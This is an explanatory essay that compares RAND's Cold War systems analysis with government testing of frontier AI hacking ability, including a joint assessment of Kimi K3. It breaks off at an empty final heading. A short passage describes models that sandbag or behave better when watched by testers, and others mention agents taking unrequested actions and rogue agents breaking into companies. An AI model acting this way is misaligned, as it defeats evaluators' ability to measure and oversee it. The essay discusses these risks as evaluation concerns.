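# Lessons from Cold War systems analysis for national-security assessments of frontier AI

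## What was Cold War systems analysis?

Systems analysis compares the costs, effects and risks of different ways to reach an objective, to help someone choose among them. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, developed it after 1946 to advise the US Air Force, and later the Pentagon, on weapons and strategy. Many of the weapons did not exist yet, and nobody could test them in a real nuclear war. Governments now have a similar problem with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They have to judge what the models can do and how dangerous they are before the evidence is complete.

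### The wartime forerunner

During the Second World War, scientists working for the Allied forces looked for better ways to use existing equipment. This work became known as operations research. For example, the Allies had too few escort ships to guard every merchant ship in the Atlantic individually against German submarines (U-boats), so merchant ships sailed in convoys, and the scientists studied how large the convoys should be.

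*Convoying and Escorting of Shipping*, a chapter from the US Navy's account of its wartime research, covers 114 convoys that crossed part of the western North Atlantic between July 1942 and March 1943. U-boats sank about one ship per convoy, whether the convoy had 10 to 29 merchant ships or 50 to 69, and both groups had nearly the same number of escorts. A ship in one of the larger convoys was therefore about a third as likely to be sunk as a ship in one of the smaller ones.

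This was partly because a torpedo fired from the side could cross only three or four columns of ships, so adding columns did not let the submarine hit more ships. Lloyd, MacKay and Price (2025) also explain in *The Strength of the Wolf is the Pack* that when a navy merges four convoys into one, the new convoy has four times as many escorts as each original but only twice the perimeter to guard, so a U-boat trying to slip inside meets a screen twice as dense.

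Even here, the answer depended on what analysts measured. Convoys kept ships waiting in port and made fast ships sail slowly. From a sample of US coastal trade in June 1943, the Navy's analysts calculated that convoyed ships carried only 69 percent of the cargo they could have carried sailing alone. They then assumed monthly losses at sea of 4 percent in convoy and 20 percent outside it. On those figures, ships sailing alone would have delivered more cargo in total for the first six or seven months. Convoys were therefore the better choice for reducing sinkings, but the better choice for delivering cargo depended on how long the war would last.

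The case for large convoys also rested partly on German tactics. U-boat commanders preferred to get inside a convoy and pick off ships at close range. In 1940, British Admiralty staff had worried that U-boats would instead stand well off and fire into the whole mass of ships, but the U-boats never adopted that tactic. If they had, ships in a large convoy would have been in more danger once it was found, because a large convoy fills more of the horizon and a torpedo is more likely to hit something. Lloyd and colleagues simulated such an attack on a real 1942 convoy and got 1.81 ships sunk per U-boat, compared with 1.07 in the actual battle. The simulated figure is rough, since it comes from one convoy and a model that gives the escorts little to do.

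### Planning for a war ten years away

After 1945 the Air Force wanted advice on which weapons to develop, which meant planning for forces up to 10 or 15 years ahead. Hitch (1955), in *An Appreciation of Systems Analysis*, compared this task with a typical wartime one, choosing a formation for bombers attacking Germany. The wartime analyst already knew the aircraft, the bombs, the targets and the German defenses. He had to work out perhaps sixteen cases at most, and the obvious test was which formation lost the fewest aircraft for a given amount of damage. An analyst planning a future bomber knows none of these things in advance. Even ten variables with four possible values each give 4<sup>10</sup> combinations, which is more than a million.

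Making a best guess about each unknown does not solve this problem. If ten independent guesses each have a 60 percent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.6<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.6 percent, so a plan built on them will almost certainly be for a future that does not happen.

Analysts also could not use combat to correct the mistakes. The Navy could change the size of its convoys and count the sinkings over the next few months, but nobody could do that with a nuclear war. *Systems Analysis and Policy Planning* (Quade and Boucher, 1968), which grew out of RAND's courses for officers and officials, presents calculation as a substitute for the missing experience. The Soviet Union also had the same ten years to respond to whatever the Americans built. Hitch remarked that the enemy himself probably did not know what he would do in 1960.

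Wohlstetter (1958), in *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design*, used the B-36, a very long-range American bomber, to show that a weapon's objectives could change faster than anyone could build it. The Air Force conceived the B-36 in 1941 as a hedge against the loss of Britain. By 1943 Britain was safe, and the bomber had become a hedge against failure in the Pacific islands, then against trouble with another bomber, the B-29. After the victory in Europe, it was a way to reach a future enemy if other countries were slow to grant bases. Only the atomic bomb made it a serious threat across such distances. Wohlstetter did not blame the Air Force for any of this and thought many of its decisions were correct in context.

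The main difference between operations research and systems analysis is how settled the goal is, though Quade and Boucher saw no sharp line between them. In operations research, people mostly agree on what "more efficient" means. In systems analysis, they often have to work out what they should be trying to do. Quade and Boucher illustrate the difference with household shopping. A man who wants a washing machine can compare each model's capacity with its cost over five years. If he and his wife have only decided to spend more on living well, and are choosing between a car, a piano and a trip to Europe, finding the prices is easier than deciding which they would value most.

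### RAND and its economists

The US Army Air Forces set up Project RAND (short for "research and development") at the Douglas Aircraft Company to retain the civilian scientists who had helped win the war. INFORMS's *RAND Corporation* dates the contract to December 1945, while RAND's *Our History* dates the project's creation to 1946. The first assignment was to design a "world-circling spaceship", or satellite, within three weeks.

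In May 1948 RAND left the aircraft manufacturer Douglas and became an independent nonprofit corporation. The Ford Foundation made this possible with an interest-free loan and a guarantee for a bank loan, which together gave RAND $1 million in operating funds, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Ford Helps Privatize RAND*. RAND still relied on its military sponsor, the Air Force, which kept paying for research.

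RAND's early staff were largely mathematicians and engineers. *New York Conference of Social Scientists* (RAND, 1948) records that a conference in New York in September 1947 was the first step toward a social science program. Charles Hitch headed an economics division from 1948 to 1961, according to Watts's *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments* (2017). RAND needed social scientists because its studies raised questions outside engineering. An engineer can estimate how much speed a bomber loses if it carries more fuel, but judging whether the extra range is worth the money, given what else it could buy, takes an economist, and judging how Moscow might react takes someone who studies governments. Hitch thought that nobody was expert in more than one or two of the fields that a typical study drew on.

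### The elements and the cycle

Quade and Boucher list five elements in any analysis of a choice. The objective is what the decision-maker wants to achieve. The alternatives are the possible means, and they need not be similar. Shelters, anti-aircraft defenses, attacks on the enemy's forces and the threat of retaliation are all ways to protect civilians from bombing. The costs are what one gives up by choosing an alternative. Most can be measured in money, but in a campaign against guerrillas the deaths of bystanders are also a cost, partly because they may bring the guerrillas new recruits.

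The fourth element is a model, a simplified representation of the situation that lets the analyst estimate what each alternative would cost and achieve. It can be a computer program, a war game or a description in words. The last element is a criterion, the test used to rank the alternatives.

*Military Systems Analysis* (Quade 1963) divides the work into four stages: formulating the problem, searching for data, building a model and exploring its consequences, and interpreting the results. The 1968 volume adds verification by experiment, but says that military analysts often have to do this indirectly or not at all. The stages overlap, and one pass is seldom enough. The analyst goes back to question the assumptions, look for new alternatives and reconsider the objective until he is satisfied or runs out of time or money.

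### Buying a missile

In Quade and Boucher's example, someone proposes a new missile to replace or supplement the Minuteman, the American missile then in service. The new missile would fit the same silos and be more accurate and reliable, but it would carry a lighter payload and cost somewhat more. The Air Force must decide whether to freeze the design and plan to buy it.

The analyst first asks what the Air Force is deciding. It may be choosing the makeup of its missile force, or it may only need to know whether to continue developing the new missile. He also has to decide whether to compare that missile with the Minuteman alone or with bombers as well.

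The analyst next specifies the objective, which in this example is deterrence. Nobody can measure deterrence directly, so the analyst uses a proxy measure, something countable that stands in for it. Here the proxy is the number of people the missiles could kill. The analyst chooses this grim measure because accuracy matters less for it than it would for sparing civilians. If the accurate missile still comes out ahead on a measure that does not favor it, the case for it is stronger.

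The analyst must also leave things out. He does not, for example, try to find the best ground-attack weapon for the Tactical Air Command at the same time. RAND used the term "suboptimization" for finding the best answer to a smaller problem, which may be a poor answer to the larger one. Analysts can't avoid this, because no one can decide everything at once, so the skill lies in choosing which questions to separate. Hitch thought an analyst could safely compare bigger bombers with aerial refueling in isolation for a force based in the United States. He did not think the choice between American and overseas bases could be isolated in this way, because overseas bases affected so much else, including politics.

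For the costs, the analyst can fix a budget and work out how large a force of each type it would buy, counting crews, ground equipment and years of maintenance. He then writes a scenario for how the war begins and uses a model of the campaign to estimate how it goes. Quade and Boucher give invented results for three candidate systems:

| Estimated outcome for the same budget | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
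| Enemy targets destroyed | 80 | 100 | 150 |
| Hours to destroy 50 targets | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| US lives lost (millions) | 20 | 25 | 50 |
| Cost to the enemy of halving its losses ($ billions) | 3 | 12 | 180 |

RAND's early rule was to choose the system that destroyed the most targets for the money, which here is C. Another approach could combine all four rows in a formula, such as the number of targets destroyed times the natural logarithm of the enemy's cost, divided by the product of lives lost and hours taken. The scores are then 4.4 for A, 5.0 for B and 3.9 for C, which puts B first and C last. Using a square root instead of the logarithm is no more or less reasonable, but it changes the scores to 6.9, 6.9 and 10.1, which puts C first again. A decision-maker might instead pick A, reasoning that threatening 80 targets deters as well as threatening 150, and that C is so menacing that it would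 leave the enemy no choice but to attack.

So any of the three can come first on the same estimates, depending on the test, even if everyone trusts the model. RAND's economists called the difficulty of finding the right test the criterion problem.

The table also covers only one way for the war to start and one set of enemy forces, so the analyst needs another table for each other case. He varies the uncertain numbers to see whether the ranking changes. If no system does well across the cases, he may try to design a fourth. Hitch thought the method was arguably most valuable for prompting people to invent better systems. If the ranking depends on something nobody can know yet, it may make more sense to ask whether to keep developing the new missile and decide later than to ask which missile to buy now.

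### What its practitioners claimed

The alternatives to systems analysis were intuition, the advice of a single expert, or a committee. Quade and Boucher claimed that other people could retrace the steps of an analysis, find the judgments it still contained and replace them with their own, whereas committees tend to reach their findings by bargaining and rarely explain their reasons. Wohlstetter similarly said that critics of the assumptions in RAND's studies were sometimes right, but that military staff studies also rested on assumptions, which were harder to see than RAND's.

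Hitch gave an example from air defense. The Air Force had been arming certain interceptors so that each had a 50 percent chance of destroying a bomber it met, which seemed excellent by the standards of the last war. RAND looked at the cost of the whole system. Getting an interceptor into position to fire was so expensive that extra armament barely changed the total. The extra armament would raise the chance of a kill by nearly half and reduce the aircraft's performance by about 5 percent. Hitch admitted that this hardly needed a systems analysis, and he was sure that some officers had worked it out without one. But the Air Force did not change its practice until RAND presented the study.

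Hitch also gave a less obvious example, in which a country has placed its air defenses as well as it can and then gets more. According to game theory, the mathematics of conflict between opponents who anticipate each other, most of the new defenses should go to targets that are already defended. Stronger defenses leave the attacker relatively weaker, and a weaker attacker has to concentrate on the most valuable targets to achieve anything. Most people, Hitch included, would instead protect places that had no defenses before.

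These examples call for some caution because they come from practitioners explaining the method to their customers, though the same people also taught its weaknesses. *Analysis for Military Decisions* (Quade, 1964) published lectures meant to show decision-makers the possible abuses of analysis as well as its uses. Hitch warned that a badly chosen criterion could easily produce "the optimal system for the wrong war at the wrong time", and he conceded that on results alone the case for analyzing broad problems was "comparatively unproved". Quade and Boucher, by contrast, held that systems analysis gave better results than any alternative. Hitch's position seems safer, because the nuclear war that would have tested the biggest studies never took place.

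They agreed that an analysis could not prove a policy to be the best one. Quade and Boucher quote Alain Enthoven, who ran the Pentagon's systems analysis office after the Defense Department took up the method in the 1960s. Enthoven said an analyst can find the best way to hunt submarines with a given set of ships and aircraft, because the only value judgment is that sinking enemy submarines is desirable. He thought that on national policy, an analyst could only trace what each alternative implied and show the policy-maker where value judgments were involved.

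## What do governments assess in frontier AI, and how does the task differ from RAND's?

RAND's analysts compared weapons that their client, the Air Force, was thinking of buying. Officials who assess frontier AI mostly examine products that private companies have already built and plan to release regardless of what the officials conclude. In the United States and Britain, two small government bodies do much of this work.

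### The two testing bodies

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), relies on companies' consent to test their models. According to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, the American developers Anthropic and OpenAI have let CAISI test models before release since 2024, and many other leading developers have since agreed to do the same. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the early agreements left out some frontier companies and made no provision for telling the public about the tests.

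CAISI also tests Chinese models, including Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released in November 2025. CAISI found it the most capable Chinese model at the time, but only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1 and still behind the leading American models. In *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, Hsiao (2026) relayed a report that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing on what leading models can do. CAISI published another assessment of a Chinese model the next month, so any such instruction did not stop publication altogether.

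The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. By its own account, it has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to top models. It has tested frontier models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It has also studied how chatbots persuade people, and it researches ways to keep models under human control.

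UK AISI tests models' hacking ability in two ways. Narrow tasks check specific skills at four levels of difficulty. In "cyber ranges", which are simulated computer networks with built-in weaknesses, a model has to plan and carry out a long attack from start to finish.

### The June 2026 order and the testing framework

*Executive Order 14409* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, concerns access to new AI models. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set a capability threshold, a level of measured ability at which the government will act. A model above the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

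The order also told agencies to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building would qualify. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and it can help choose those partners. The early access is partly meant for defense, since a partner that runs critical infrastructure could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in its own systems. The public release may come after the release to partners.

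The order says it authorizes no mandatory license or preclearance for new models. The administration has other powers, though, and separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, as the Congressional Research Service notes.

On August 3 the White House said the framework was final. A White House official told reporters that agencies had met the deadline and were discussing next steps, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The tests measure a model's offensive hacking ability before its wide release. They cover finding vulnerabilities and penetrating outside networks, according to an official cited in The Yeshiva World's *AI OVERSIGHT* (2026).

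Little else is public. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang 2026) reported that the White House had disclosed neither the metrics nor a start date. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) still listed as unknown which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters a good deal for UK AISI, which depends on such access. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration was still withholding key documents in early November.

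The order's threshold concerns only hacking ability. A model that was poor at hacking would not become a covered frontier model, however much it could help someone design a pathogen. Officials could still test for that danger under CAISI's separate agreements, but the result would not trigger early access under the order.

### Five questions, and the decisions they serve

Assessors have to ask narrower questions than whether a model is "dangerous" or "safe", because a model can look alarming in one respect and harmless in another. They can ask what the model can do, how much it would help an attacker, whether its safeguards hold, how it behaves without supervision, or how it compares with rivals' models.

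A capability evaluation tests what a model can do under stated conditions. Results depend on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and effort that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. A model that fails on one try with no tools may succeed on its tenth try with a debugger. Results also vary between tests of the same general skill. When UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, it saw continued improvement on capture-the-flag challenges, which are self-contained hacking puzzles. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the improvement on long simulated attacks as "significant". Under the June order, a model's assessed capabilities determine whether the government asks to see it early.

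Uplift is how much more a person or group achieves with a model than with the other means available to them. A capable model can provide little uplift. Suppose 30 of 100 novices complete an attack with a new model, and 28 of 100 complete it with a search engine and older models. The new model's uplift for novices is only two percentage points, so keeping it from them would achieve little. Officials need this figure when deciding whether to restrict who can use a model. Measuring it requires a comparison group of people without the model, which makes it slower and more expensive than running a benchmark.

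Safeguards are the training and filters that lead a model to refuse harmful requests. If testers get past them easily, the developer can strengthen them before release or limit release to trusted customers. This works for a closed model, which runs only on servers that the developer or its partners control. It works much less well for an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and remove the safeguards.

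Unsupervised behavior matters most when the government is the customer. An AI agent, a model that takes actions through software tools, may do things nobody asked it to do. Stanciuc notes that the August announcement came weeks after rogue agents had broken into real companies. An agency considering an agent for its own network needs to know how often the agent takes unrequested actions and whether monitoring would catch them. A presidential memorandum of June 5, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, directs national-security agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". A model's score on a hacking test does not show whether it meets that standard.

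Comparisons with rivals' models mostly help with timing. UK AISI estimated in July 2026 that two leading open-weight models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. So if a closed model finds a new way into a widely used program, defenders have perhaps half a year to repair it before anyone can download a model with similar ability. Ministers could use the same comparison when deciding on export controls or research funding, but they would also need to know why the gap was changing.

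### The Kimi K3 assessment

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish its weights by July 27. UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of the model's hacking ability on July 23 and updated it on August 12. The assessment (CAISI 2026) addresses three of the five questions: what Kimi K3 can do, how it compares with other models, and, more briefly, whether its safeguards hold.

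One of the tests was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model has to write a working program that exploits each one. The benchmark measures progress through a series of milestones, from reproducing a crash, through reading and writing memory at will, to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target.

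The other test was The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had a limit of 100 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Kimi K3 made ten attempts.

The testers compared Kimi K3 with GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model for hacking as of June, and with the strongest American models. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, notes that the testers did not name the American models, but gives the American average on ExploitBench.

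| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Strongest US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Vulnerabilities exploited to full code execution, of 41 | 0 | not reported | 20 |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench without ever reaching the top of the ladder, because the benchmark gives credit for partial progress. In the network simulation, it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Four closed models had done so in earlier tests, the two most reliable in six and seven of ten attempts. CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or carry out attacks during the tests.

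The assessment also places the models on a single scale of hacking ability, using a method inspired by item response theory, which is used in educational testing to estimate people's ability and the difficulty of questions together. On CAISI's scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, so a lead of *d* points multiplies them by 10<sup>*d*/400</sup>. If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 400 points above it has odds of ten to one, or a chance of about 91 percent. A model 200 points above it has a chance of about 76 percent.

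The error bars on the graphs show 95 percent confidence intervals. Kimi K3's interval on the combined scale is wider than the other models' because its score comes only from ExploitBench, while theirs draw on more tasks and more kinds of hacking.

The small number of attempts makes some conclusions less certain than others. By a standard calculation that treats attempts as independent, zero successes in 41 tries is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9 percent. Even 9 percent is far below the American models' 20 in 41, so the gap in full exploits looks solid, at least for V8. One success in ten attempts at the network is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.3 to 45 percent. An organization worried about its own defenses can't determine from ten attempts whether Kimi K3 succeeds once in a hundred attempts or four times in ten.

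CAISI says that the results are preliminary and come from a small set of benchmarks, and that the testers ran only some of their evaluations because of how Moonshot hosted the model. It also says that the simulated network has no active defenders or defensive software, that a model is not penalized for setting off alarms, and that the designers built in a path to the goal.

The testers turned off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their maximum ability, but the public versions have those safeguards on. The scores therefore compare the models' abilities, not how much help an outside attacker could get from them. Kimi K3 was less capable, but its safeguards let an attacker use the ability it had. The assessment did not test the American models with safeguards on, so it can't show which model would have helped an attacker more.

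### What a systems analyst would find missing

The table below uses Quade and Boucher's five elements, set out earlier for the choice of a missile, to show how far the assessment goes toward a decision. The right-hand column is illustrative and does not come from either institute.

| Element | In the Kimi K3 assessment | What a full analysis might add |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | None | Limit the damage from AI-assisted attacks over the next year |
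| Alternatives | None; the comparison is between AI models | Faster patching, warnings to small firms, limits on hosting the model, no action |
| Costs | None | Staff time, faults from rushed patches, loss of the model's legitimate uses |
| Model | A benchmark and a simulated network | A link from test scores to break-ins at real organizations |
| Criterion | Success rates and steps completed, which rank AI models | A test that ranks the government's options |

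Of the elements of a systems analysis, only the analytical model is really present, and it covers only part of what an analyst would need. GLM-5.2 and the American systems are not alternatives in Quade and Boucher's sense, because no government was choosing which of them should exist.

The two institutes set out to measure hacking ability and did so within a week of the launch. They supplied data for Quade's four stages, and other officials may have done the rest of the work in private.

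But the same data can support different responses. One official could stress that Kimi K3 scored less than half as much as the American models and conclude that the United States was comfortably ahead. Another could stress that the model had permissive safeguards, had taken over a whole simulated network, and would be available for anyone to download within four days. She might want to warn small companies that afternoon. Both officials could accept every number in the assessment, and better testing would not resolve their disagreement, because their objectives differ. The first wants to stay ahead of China, and the second wants to protect companies from break-ins.

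### How the task differs from RAND's

The Air Force paid for its weapons, wrote their specifications and could cancel them, but private companies decide which frontier AI models to build and when to release them. The Congressional Research Service warns that the government may not see a model in time if a major developer declines to take part in the voluntary framework. Moonshot, which makes Kimi K3, is outside the reach of American and British agreements. CAISI can't recommend that Moonshot build a different model the way RAND could recommend a different bomber, so the options left to a government are mostly about defenses, access, timing and what it buys for itself.

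The work also moves much faster. RAND planned for forces a decade or more ahead. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights within eleven days of launching it. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out in October, with open weights in November. UK AISI reported on December 8 in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the new model performed about as well on three new cyber ranges as Claude Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June. Neither model completed the hardest range. Anthropic had stronger models by then, so the gap of several months had roughly held. But an official who had taken the July finding to mean that Chinese open models could not yet do this would have been out of date before the end of the year.

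The speed of AI development also helps assessors. They can check forecasts about AI capabilities against a new generation of models within months, so they can find out fairly soon whether an estimate of the gap was accurate. In this respect, the task is closer to wartime operations research than to RAND's nuclear studies.

RAND's analysts could assume that nobody wanted a missile for everyday uses, but an AI model that can write an exploit can also repair the software, tutor a student or draft a contract. Restricting a model therefore means losing benefits unrelated to security. UK AISI tracks the risks of open-weight models but also lists their benefits, such as private hosting, adaptation to specific tasks, and safety research.

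RAND routinely worked out how large a force a fixed budget would buy. That method works less well for AI models because copying a file of weights costs almost nothing, although running many copies at once still takes a lot of computing hardware. UK AISI also points out that once a developer releases a model's weights, users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the model. Officials therefore have to assess an open-weight model correctly before release, whereas if they underestimate a closed model, its developer can still add filters or withdraw it.

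AI assessors have one major advantage over RAND, which is that they can run the system they are assessing. The testers gave Kimi K3 ten attempts at the same network and counted the steps. Assessors can also repeat a test with different tools, change one condition, or give the task to another laboratory. But they can't run the wider event they fear, such as a wave of attacks on hospitals whose staff would notice and respond.

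This advantage weakens if a model behaves differently when someone is testing it. A language model receives its test as text, which may contain clues that the situation is artificial. A model that held back its ability would score too low on capability, and one that behaved better under observation would seem safer to leave unsupervised than it was. RAND expected the Soviet Union to adapt to American plans, but nobody expected a missile or bomber to perform differently because it was being observed.

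### Is AI like nuclear weapons?

In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), Michael Vermeer of RAND compared AI with nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer concluded that the governance model used for nuclear technology may suit AI if AI poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor and control.

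Frontier AI arguably meets these conditions. Training a leading model takes large data centers full of specialized chips, which few organizations can afford and which are hard to hide. The worst harms people fear have not happened, so governments have to prepare for them without experience, much as they did for nuclear war. Rival states also watch each other's progress and worry about falling behind.

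The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest once a model has been trained. A country that wants a bomb needs its own fissile material, but anyone with enough hardware can download Kimi K3 and run it. Vermeer thought that AI that is accessible but may pose great risks might be better governed like genetic engineering. The Congressional Research Service compares the June order's treatment of AI to that of sensors, lasers and avionics, which have both civilian and military uses and come under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls.

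The nuclear comparison therefore fits the making of frontier models better than their spread, and closed models better than open ones. A government that relied on it might focus on watching data centers and prepare too little for models that are already public. Governments can learn from RAND even if AI resembles nuclear weapons less closely. RAND's analysts had to advise on decisions that couldn't be delayed until the evidence was in, against a rival who was also making plans. Both conditions hold for AI, whether or not it turns out to be as destructive as the bomb.

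## Why did the Air Force reject RAND's first large bomber study?

RAND's first large bomber study took more than three years, and the Air Force rejected its main recommendation. Edwin Paxson's team compared hundreds of thousands of ways to equip a bomber force against the Soviet Union and recommended a cheap turboprop, whose turbine engines turn propellers. RAND issued the study in March 1950 as Strategic Bombing Systems Analysis (R-173). The Air Force was already ordering jets and continued to do so. RAND's own economists then argued that Paxson had used the wrong criteria to rank the bombers, a problem that more calculation would not have fixed.

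### A mathematical science of war

The ambition behind R-173 came from Warren Weaver, who had run the Applied Mathematics Panel of the government's wartime research office. In a classified essay of January 1946, he sketched a general theory of air warfare in which analysts would quantify the "military worth" of a weapon or plan. He defined worth much as a business owner might define profit, as the largest excess of return over cost. Frank Collbohm, who was setting up Project RAND, tried to hire Weaver to direct it. Weaver declined but recommended John Williams, a wartime colleague who shared his ambition.

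The bomber study, begun that year, was meant to develop the new method and to tell the Air Force something useful about the bombers it would soon have. An interim study in 1946 dealt almost entirely with engineering, such as how an aircraft's weight, payload, engines and wings affect one another. By June 1947 the team was also estimating, for each year up to 1955, the chances that bases would be usable, that a bomber would get past Soviet defenses, that its crew would find the target and that the bomb would work.

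Paxson, who had done operations research for American bombers in England during the war, took over the main analysis in 1947. He wanted to describe every part of a single atomic attack on Soviet industry with equations, and each part turned out to need more equations. Choosing the best shape, size and engines for the aircraft would have taken well over a hundred, and the team's model of air combat gave results that differed greatly from wartime experience. Watts, a former head of the Pentagon's program analysis office, describes a project that used more and more of RAND's resources with no sign of finishing.

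In June 1949 the Air Force asked RAND how wide a new atomic bomb should be. Collbohm used this modest request to press Paxson for a result, and Paxson narrowed his problem. He now asked which atomic bombs and aircraft would do the most damage in the initial strike, given a fixed amount of fissile material and a fixed budget to buy and run a bomber force for four years.

Even the narrower problem involved no fewer than 400,000 combinations of bomb and bomber. Paxson's team ranked them by three ratios:

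- damage per dollar, meaning the most damage for a fixed cost, without regard to losses
- damage per pound of aircraft lost
- damage per aircrew lost

All three tests favored a turboprop that would fly without refueling. The best aircraft weighed about 107,000 pounds at takeoff when judged by damage per dollar or damage per pound lost, and about 170,000 pounds when judged by damage per crew lost. The crew test counts a lost crew the same whatever the size of the aircraft, so aircraft that each do more damage score better.

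The calculations were far more precise than the information behind them. Watts thinks the strike Paxson had in mind resembled a January 1949 war plan, which called for 133 atomic bombs on industrial sites in 70 Soviet cities. American planners' most recent targeting data were German aerial photographs from 1942 and 1943, and crews could not be certain of finding the cities at night or in bad weather.

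### The objections

General George Kenney of the Air University, where the Air Force educated its officers, wrote to the chief of staff in June 1950 to complain about these "budget" bombers. In a detailed critique, his staff argued that the case for turboprops depended on the Air Force having little money, and that jets would be more efficient if it had more.

The staff also objected that the study considered only one strike. Paxson gave no value to aircraft that came home and could fly again, and a study of several strikes would probably have favored the jet. In an invented example, the same money buys 100 turboprops or 60 jets, and on each mission the defenders shoot down half the turboprops but only a fifth of the jets before they can drop their bombs. In the first strike, 50 turboprops or 48 jets reach their targets, which gives the turboprops a slight advantage. In the second, 25 turboprops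 or about 38 jets get through. Over both strikes the jets deliver about 86 attacks and the turboprops 75, and the jets' lead grows with every further mission.

Paxson's scenario also left out other ways to use the force. The Air Force might have wanted to make a limited first strike, to give Moscow a reason to halt an offensive in Europe, or to aim at Soviet nuclear forces instead of cities.

The team also assumed that American bombs would still have yields of thousands of tons of TNT in 1960. In late January 1950, weeks before RAND issued the study, President Truman announced that the United States would pursue the hydrogen bomb, with yields in the millions of tons. Watts thinks the analysis was too far along by then to change. A bigger bomb could have altered the choice of bomber, because the more damage one aircraft can do, the more it may be worth paying to get it to its target. American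 scientists tested a thermonuclear device in November 1952, and the first production hydrogen bomb entered service in 1955. In July 1952, before the test, RAND economists Hitch and Capron were already considering how such weapons would change both bombing and air defense in *Implications of Potential Weapon Developments for Strategic Bombing and Air Defense* (1952).

### Jets, budgets and hindsight

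The assumption of a tight budget proved wrong within months. Truman's budget for fiscal year 1950 had held defense spending to $14.3 billion, and some senior Air Force officers sympathized with a study that took this limit seriously. After North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the Defense Department's budget authority rose to over $47 billion for 1951 and over $60 billion for 1952.

In any case, the Air Force had committed to jets before Paxson finished the study. In late 1948 it ordered 87 medium-range B-47s and agreed with Boeing on an all-jet design for the long-range B-52. It eventually bought more than 2,000 B-47s. The B-52 entered service in 1955, and Watts reported in 2017 that the Air Force still had 76 B-52s and expected to fly them until at least 2040.

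The B-52's long service does less to vindicate the officers who rejected the turboprop than Watts believes, because Paxson had asked about one strike by a force maintained for four years, not about decades of use in other roles. Paxson also could not have known in March that a war would begin in June. A fairer criticism is that his recommendation held for only one budget and one kind of war, and that officers at the Air University could name plausible changes that would reverse it.

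Those officers had no reliable forecast of their own. In a history of the B-52 excerpted in Acquisition Talk's *B-52 Development and Defense Lessons from Armen Alchian* (2018), Mark Mandeles found that the program's staff did not get the aircraft they first expected. They disagreed about the requirements and kept revising them. Mandeles thought this disorder helped because it stopped the Air Force from settling on a design too early and let it use what it learned during development.

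### The study that named no system

RAND had handled an equally large question differently two years earlier. In December 1946 General Carl Spaatz, the head of the Army Air Forces, asked for a study of how to defend the United States against air attack, including what defenses the country could afford. James Lipp, an aeronautical engineer, led the work. RAND issued the revised report, RM-28, in February 1948. It was ten pages long, and assumptions about policy took up the first half.

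Lipp's group assumed that a central purpose of American policy must be to prevent a major war, since enough atomic bombs could make large parts of the world uninhabitable. They assumed that the Soviet Union and its satellites were the only enemy that could develop the forces for an atomic attack. They also assumed that American law and tradition ruled out striking first without provocation, so the Soviet Union would have the advantage of surprise.

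One bomb could destroy a city, so even if a defense stopped 90 of 100 bombers, the country could still lose ten cities. The group judged that fully effective interception of a surprise attack between 1952 and 1960 would be "difficult or even impossible", and therefore proposed no defensive system. Instead, they suggested keeping American atomic forces in constant readiness, and argued that money spent on a first-class intelligence service would buy more protection than the same money spent on any conceivable defense.

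Watts admires RM-28 for putting the policy first, although he reports that the historian David Jardini found it as mired in complexity as the bomber study. The United States built air defenses anyway, and by mid-1957 it had 58 battalions of Nike missiles and 69 squadrons of all-weather interceptors. Someone had to choose among those weapons, but RM-28 gave the Air Force neither an answer about which to buy nor a test for deciding. Lipp's group could question the purpose of air defense because they stopped before the point where Paxson had to commit himself.

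### The economists' reply

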